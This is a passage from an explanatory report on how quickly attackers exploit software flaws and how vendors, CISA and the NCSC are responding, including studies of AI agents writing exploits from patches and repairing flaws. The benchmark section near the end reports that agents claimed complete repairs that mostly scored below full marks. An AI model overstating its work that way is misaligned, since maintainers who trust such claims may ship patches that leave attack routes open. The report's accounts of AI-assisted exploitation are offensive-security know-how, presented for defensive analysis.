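The share exploited within 31 days, including flaws attacked before the record was published, barely changed, from 38% to 39%. But attackers exploited nearly as many flaws 1 to 31 days after publication in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Faster patch diffing should increase exploitation in this window. The share exploited in that window rose from 9% to 15%, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

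This change may still have an ordinary explanation. The share in the first row fell by about as much as the share in the second rose. If vendors published CVE records a few days earlier than before, some flaws would move from the first row to the second even if attackers behaved the same way. The number of CVE records also grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, so there were more new flaws to attack.

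That growth also makes VulnCheck's median delay, which fell from 120 days to 80, harder to interpret. The median covers every flaw first exploited in the period, whatever its age, so it avoids the bias against slow attacks. But when vendors publish many more flaws, attackers have more new ones to choose from, and the median can fall even if they take as long as before to exploit each flaw.

The share attacked by the day of publication shows no steady trend either. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 23.6% for 2024 and 29.0% for 2025, and the figure for early 2026 is 23.4%.

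Other series do show a fall. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time until CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The mean is much higher because CISA lists a few flaws very late. Both figures depend on how quickly the agency works as well as on the attackers.

### Google's counts: few flaws exploited, but more than before

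Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed from January to August 2026, or about one in 431. But the researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, up from 127 in all of 2025.

The two figures are compatible because disclosures grew so quickly, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The number of flaws exploited per month rose by two thirds, from about 10.6 in 2025 to 17.6 in 2026. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) overstates this increase as nearly doubling.

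If attackers had kept to a steady rate over the 20 months, about 107 of the 268 exploited flaws would have fallen in 2026. The actual number was 141. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance if the flaws were independent, but they are not. According to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Google's researchers warned that one busy campaign or one vendor's batch of disclosures can shift counts this small.

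The 0.23% share is a good reason not to treat every new flaw as an emergency, but it can be misleading. Attackers had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws disclosed in August, so the share will probably rise. The total also includes many flaws that matter little to attackers. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) reports Google's warning that automatic numbering inflates the total, with about 5,000 CVE records for the Linux kernel alone since January 2025.

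The share of published flaws that are exploited also depends heavily on who is counting. VulnCheck found 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, seven times as many as Google, partly because it gathers reports from many other organisations and includes many WordPress plugins. It puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to published ones at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Neither percentage measures how quickly attackers exploit the few flaws they choose, or how many victims each flaw has. In the PaperCut campaign, for example, attackers compromised 395 organisations using only two flaws.

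N-days account for roughly 60% of the increase in Google's monthly totals of exploited vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that exploited zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026. Much of the increase in zero-days came in August, when attackers exploited 22, compared with an average of about 9.4 a month over the previous seven months.

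The increase was also confined to serious flaws. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates "High Risk" rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. There were 99 other exploited flaws in 2025 and 66 in the 2026 period, which is 8.25 a month in both. Google assigns the ratings itself, so part of the increase may come from how it does so, particularly if it rates a flaw higher once attackers are using it.

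### How much of the change comes from AI

Most of the fall in Mandiant's mean happened before agents could have contributed much to it. The mean fell by 70 days from 2018 to 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024. That year, GPT-4 exploited a few web flaws, most of them simple, when researchers gave it descriptions of them.

Even the Zero Day Clock's figures, taken at face value, show no clear acceleration since then. A curve through its medians for 2018 and 2021 halves about every 11 months and reaches two days in 2026. The site's actual figure for 2026 is just over a day, but it is a mean, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the time was already falling toward this level before capable agents existed.

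Attackers can also become faster by organising themselves better. Kutscher describes criminal groups that break into a network and then hand access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

Verizon made a much stronger claim about AI's effect. Its announcement, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, said that attackers' use of AI was "shrinking the window for defense from months to mere hours". But as CPO Magazine (2026) points out, the data in Verizon's report end in October 2025, before the AI developments of 2026. According to the report's patching figures, defenders also had more work to do, which would have lengthened their exposure even if attackers had not used AI. Mandiant judged that most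 successful break-ins in roughly the same period still came from human and systemic failures.

The case that AI is helping attackers is stronger in 2026, because exploited n-days increased more than zero-days, as one would expect if agents were helping attackers work from patches and advisories. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying it is possible that attackers find it easier to turn n-days into weapons with AI than to discover new zero-days. The June laboratory results show that the method works, and the discovery of exploit_agent shows that someone is trying it, but neither shows how many of the 141 flaws attackers exploited that way.

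Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that models are good with known flaws but can't yet find many important new ones, or that attackers are finding zero-days with AI and nobody has noticed. He thought the second explanation less likely. The first is hard to reconcile with the tests in which agents found previously unknown flaws in browsers and Android apps. A simpler possible explanation is that n-days take less effort to exploit and still work on many systems, so attackers have less need for zero-days.

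Another possible explanation for the growth in exploited n-days is that there are more flaws. AI is also partly responsible for this, since defenders use it to find flaws, which then become public along with their fixes. An AI research agent called Hacktron found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. Such cases were still rare in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 published flaws that Garrity could credit to AI. That rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for flaws in general, and 14 flaws are far too few to explain the growth in exploitation.

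All these statistics may also miss what agents change most, because they record only the first attack on each flaw. Attackers had already used the two PaperCut flaws as zero-days before the advisory came out, so both flaws count as having no delay after disclosure, and they would have even if the campaign with agents had never happened. To measure the effect of agents, researchers would have to record how quickly the number of victims grows after each patch and compare similar flaws from before and after 2026.

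## How defenders and disclosure rules have responded

A system remains exposed to an exploit until its owner installs the patch. In 2026, software vendors and governments tried to get systems patched sooner by releasing fixes more often and setting shorter deadlines for installing them. Security researchers argued about how long to keep a new flaw secret.

### Shorter release cycles

Attackers can often read a fix in an open-source project's public code while the project is still building and testing the version that users will install. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, keeps its reports on security flaws restricted for a time after the fix, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). But the code change is public, and in Anthropic's Firefox test the agent worked from changes like these without seeing the reports.

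Mozilla changed its Firefox release schedule twice in 2026. Until May, it published a major version every four weeks and scheduled one smaller update, called a point release, midway between them. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced up to three point releases per cycle so that users could get fixes every week. In September, Mozilla switched to a major version every two weeks. *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (Mozilla, 2026) says there will still be point releases, but fewer.

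If a fix is ready on a random day and goes into the next scheduled release, it waits on average half the interval between releases.

| Firefox schedule | Time between scheduled releases | Average wait | Longest wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until May 2026 | 14 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| From Firefox 151 | 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| From 1 September 2026 | 14 days | 7 days | 14 days |

The September schedule is nominally slower than the one it replaced. But Anthropic's researchers found that fixes waited a median of 19 days in early 2026, when releases were 14 days apart, so at least half of those fixes must have missed a release. A fix that has to wait for a major version should now reach users sooner, and Mozilla can still issue a point release for an urgent fix.

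The stated aim in both announcements is to deliver finished work sooner and make releases more predictable. Neither mentions attackers or AI. TechSpot reports that Google gave security as one reason when it announced a two-week release cycle for Chrome in March. Chrome already had weekly point releases when Firefox adopted them, according to Chipp.in.

More frequent releases mean more work for the people who support the software. Mozilla says questions from users rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a release. With a major version every two weeks, those busy periods cover ten of every 14 days instead of ten of every 28. Mozilla also expects more pressure on its volunteer translators and calls burnout "a real risk".

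Even a one-week wait is long compared with the roughly one hour that Claude Mythos Preview needed for its first Firefox exploit. A project can avoid most of the wait by keeping a fix out of the public code until release day. For Larch, this would have removed the 14 days during which attackers could read the fix and users had no new version. But the project then needs a private place to test the fix, and everyone with access to the fix must keep to the agreed date. In PHP's case, one distributor released the fixed software hours early. Microsoft has less of this problem with Windows because its source code is not public.

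Faster releases also don't help a user whose supplier or IT department is slow. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Daniel Bechenea of the security company Pentest-Tools says that vendors' progress does not make "the organizations receiving those patches any faster at deploying them". With weekly releases, the patched Larch would have come out by 17 March instead of 24 March, but the hospital would have gained nothing unless the vendor of its website software had also moved faster.

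### Deadlines for installing patches

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason, because it "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". The deadline for each flaw depends on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether CISA lists the flaw as already exploited, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. This table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

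| Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if not listed as exploited | Deadline if listed as exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
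| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

An organisation that patched PaperCut within three days of the advisory would have finished by 30 August, the day before the campaign that used agents began. It would still have needed to check for a break-in, because other attackers had used the flaws before the advisory.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines, so it's too early to know whether they can. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency had a three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Putting off the less urgent patches is meant to free up staff for the urgent ones. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day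 deadlines to be frequent, and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

AI agents could make the three-day group larger. CISA counts an attack as automatable if attackers can reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting them. Some attacks don't qualify today because a person has to adapt them to each target. If agents can do that work reliably, more flaws will need to be patched faster.

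The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issues advice, not binding on most organisations, to install routine updates on internet-facing systems within five days, according to Barnett's *When a patch can't wait*. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the NCSC expects a faster response, in some cases within 24 hours. An earlier version of the guidance, reported by The Stack, also allowed a week for operating systems and applications and two weeks for internal systems. Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme, is less demanding, with a questionnaire that asks whether an organisation installs high-risk and critical updates within 14 days of release, according to Tenable's *Key Component 5*.

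All these periods are much shorter than the 43-day median that Verizon reported for flaws known to be exploited. Part of the difficulty is organisational. Barnett points out that many companies leave patching to an outside supplier, whose contract may cover operating systems but not other applications or network equipment. When an urgent patch arrives, someone has to know which systems need it and have the authority to interrupt them. There is still good reason to patch faster. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's review of 337 incidents, published in November 2026, found that most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses and that even state-linked attackers often relied on flaws with an available patch.

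### The dispute over the 90-day period

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that the 90 days vendors commonly get to fix a flaw before it is disclosed no longer protect users. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions that he thinks AI has broken: that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, that anyone else who finds it will take their time, that the vendor has a head start on the fix, and that attackers need days or weeks after the fix to write an exploit.

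His evidence against the first two is a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online shop for free. When he reported it in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He argues that if so many honest people had found it, some dishonest ones probably had too.

Anand's argument works well for flaws that many people can find with the same AI tools, but one case doesn't show how common such flaws are. As a rough calculation, suppose criminals find a flaw at an average rate of r per day. The chance that at least one finds it within T days is then 1 − e^(−rT). The ten earlier reports came about once every four days. If we guess that one criminal finds the flaw for every 20 people who report it, the chance that a criminal finds it is 66% over 90 days but only 8% over a week. For a flaw ten times harder to find, the chances are 10% and about 1%.

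His other two examples concern different delays. With a language model's help, he turned a patch for React, a widely used framework for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The exploit could only make a site stop responding, and he tested it on his own machine. This fits the laboratory results on patches, but it concerns the time after a fix is released, while the 90-day deadline covers the time before. It is a reason to install patches faster, whatever deadline the vendor had.

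The remaining example is Dirty Frag, one of the Linux flaws that the small open-weight model later exploited. The team Xint Code had published a similar flaw, Copy Fail, on 29 April 2026, and within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers. About a week after that disclosure, Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher who found Dirty Frag, agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Someone else published details within hours, when no distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

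The Decoder says the people who broke the embargo had found the problem independently. Anand's account adds that Kim had already submitted patches publicly, so they may also have learned of it from those. The embargo failed after a few hours, so limiting it to five days instead of 90 made no difference. Dirty Frag shows that embargoes are hard to keep, but also why researchers try to keep them, since users faced a public exploit with no patch.

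The main argument for giving vendors time is that they have to find the cause of a flaw, repair it without breaking anything else and pass the fix to other companies that use the code. A rushed repair may leave part of the flaw open. The 90 days are a maximum, so a vendor that can fix a flaw in a week can do so. Anand wants vendors to treat every critical report as an emergency and researchers to push for shorter deadlines. Both proposals are compatible with keeping some kind of limit for flaws that take months to fix.

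The details of a flaw are useful to defenders too. Without them, an administrator can't easily tell whether a system is affected, look for signs of a break-in or block the attack until a patch arrives. Owners of Linux machines, for example, could stop Copy Fail by disabling one kernel component. A week later they needed the details of Dirty Frag, because that step did nothing against it.

Whether to publish details soon after a patch depends on which attackers could work them out themselves. A strong model can often turn a patch into an exploit within hours, so withholding the explanation does little to stop an attacker who has such a model. But the small model in the worm experiment exploited the two Linux flaws using instructions that others had published. Withholding a finished exploit for a few weeks could therefore still protect users from attackers with weaker models. Publishing an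 early description of the flaw and its warning signs would give defenders most of what they need.

### Agents as attackers and repairers

If agents can repair flaws as well as they exploit them, vendors could use them to keep up. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, compared the two abilities on the same flaws. Their largest set has 209 disclosed memory-safety flaws from 46 open-source projects. For each flaw, an agent had to write an attack in one task and a repair in another, starting from the same crash report each time.

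| Agent | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) | Repairs minus attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | +6.7 points |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were clearly better at attacking than at repairing. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repairing, but that difference could be due to chance. It also came from weaker attacks, since GPT-5.3-Codex repaired almost as many flaws as GPT-5.5. Among flaw types with at least ten cases, the gap was widest for Opus 4.7 on use-after-free flaws, where it exploited all 20 but repaired only 11.

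Both tasks were easier than real attacks and repairs. An attack only had to reproduce the visible signs of the flaw, which is closer to a proof of concept than to a full exploit. A repair passed if the program built and no longer showed those signs, even if the repair broke something else.

The team tested cryptographic flaws separately, using public vulnerabilities and constructed puzzles. On these flaws, agents scored higher on repair in both software environments, by 0.60 in one and 0.20 in the other on a scale from 0 to 1.

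Agents did worse at repair on software with undisclosed flaws. Heldt and colleagues built five such environments, one around an invented variant of a protocol. They had reported the real flaws privately, so agents could not look up an advisory or a fix. Across seven agents, the average score was 0.36 for attack and 0.19 for repair. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three, and in two of those three no agent scored anything for repair. A higher attack score doesn't prove that the agents were better at attack than at repair, because the two tasks have different scoring rules and a repair also had to keep the software working. The gap between results on disclosed and undisclosed flaws can't show an effect of memory either, since the programs, agents and scoring all differed.

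Whenever a change to the code stopped the original exploit, Heldt and colleagues then tried at least one other. Another exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests, or 18%. Some tests were on unfinished repairs, and many were on successive versions of the same software, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches.

In a harsher experiment, a defending agent and an attacking agent took turns, and the attacker could read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. But the defender also lost if its patch broke the software or failed to build. The team examined only five rounds in detail, so it is unknown how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a working patch. In at least one round, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in.

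The agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. In a sample of runs on the undisclosed flaws, they claimed 12 complete repairs, nine of which received less than full marks. Telling agents where the flaw was helped in some environments. A structured instruction to review their work improved one of nine results and left the rest unchanged.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

Automated repair could shorten the time between the report of a flaw and its fix. Agents in BountyBench stopped the known exploit in up to 90% of repair tasks, and those in Heldt and colleagues' tests repaired 57% to 85% of the disclosed flaws. Maintainers still need to check the repairs, because one who trusts an agent's claim of success may publish a patch that leaves another way in, and attackers will learn from the patch where to look. Vendors can reduce this risk by having other agents attack each repair before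 release. Faster repair doesn't shorten the later delay between a patch's release and its installation. Ramirez (2026) reports in *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* that the NCSC recommends reducing that delay with automatic updates and "hot patching", which updates software without a restart. A faulty automatic update can cause an outage on many machines at once, and The Stack notes that the NCSC also tells organisations to test updates and consider installing them in stages.

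Restricting the strongest models delays attackers' exploits and gives vendors time to search their own products with a model that most attackers don't have. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* gives this as the reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public. The Anthropic tests suggest that the delay was real in June 2026, when publicly available models wrote far fewer exploits than Mythos Preview. But a DeepSeek model was enough for the PaperCut attacker, and open-weight models have since come closer to the best closed ones. Australia's signals intelligence agency, quoted in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, had already warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume that attackers would lag the best models by many months. Restrictions also have drawbacks for defenders. Small projects and independent researchers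 may not get access, and everyone else has to install patches for the flaws that the chosen vendors find.

Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, prevent most errors like the one in Larch. They leave fewer flaws to patch, though they don't make patching faster. The NCSC wants vendors to use them, together with hardware such as CHERI, a UK-led processor design that limits which memory each piece of code can reach. Rewriting a large program can take years and introduce new mistakes, so switching languages will not help much with the systems attackers are targeting now. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaw. Attackers broke into 440 installations of PaperCut, which is written in Java.

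Containing an attack may help sooner. In ExploitGym, fewer than a third of Mythos Preview's successful exploits still worked with the usual defences switched on. The agents could have adapted if they had faced those defences from the start, but the large drop suggests that the defences are worth keeping on.

Some systems can't be patched quickly, because an interruption would be dangerous or the vendor no longer supports them. Their owners can disconnect them from the internet, limit who can reach them or turn off the vulnerable feature, so that fewer attackers can exploit the flaw during the delay. CISA's deadlines reflect this. If a flaw must be patched within three days on a public server, the deadline may be 60 days on a server that outsiders can't reach. In the PaperCut campaign, a Cloudflare firewall stopped at least one attack before the agents got in.

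Isolating a system means giving up whatever its connection was used for. The hospital in the Larch example could not take its patient website offline for weeks, but it could have stopped accepting compressed files from 2 April, when the exploit appeared, until it installed the update on 20 April. Patients would have had to send documents some other way for 18 days. The hospital would also have needed to know that its website contained Larch, and its vendor might not have told it. For equipment that will never get another patch, isolation is only a temporary measure, and the NCSC advises replacing the equipment.
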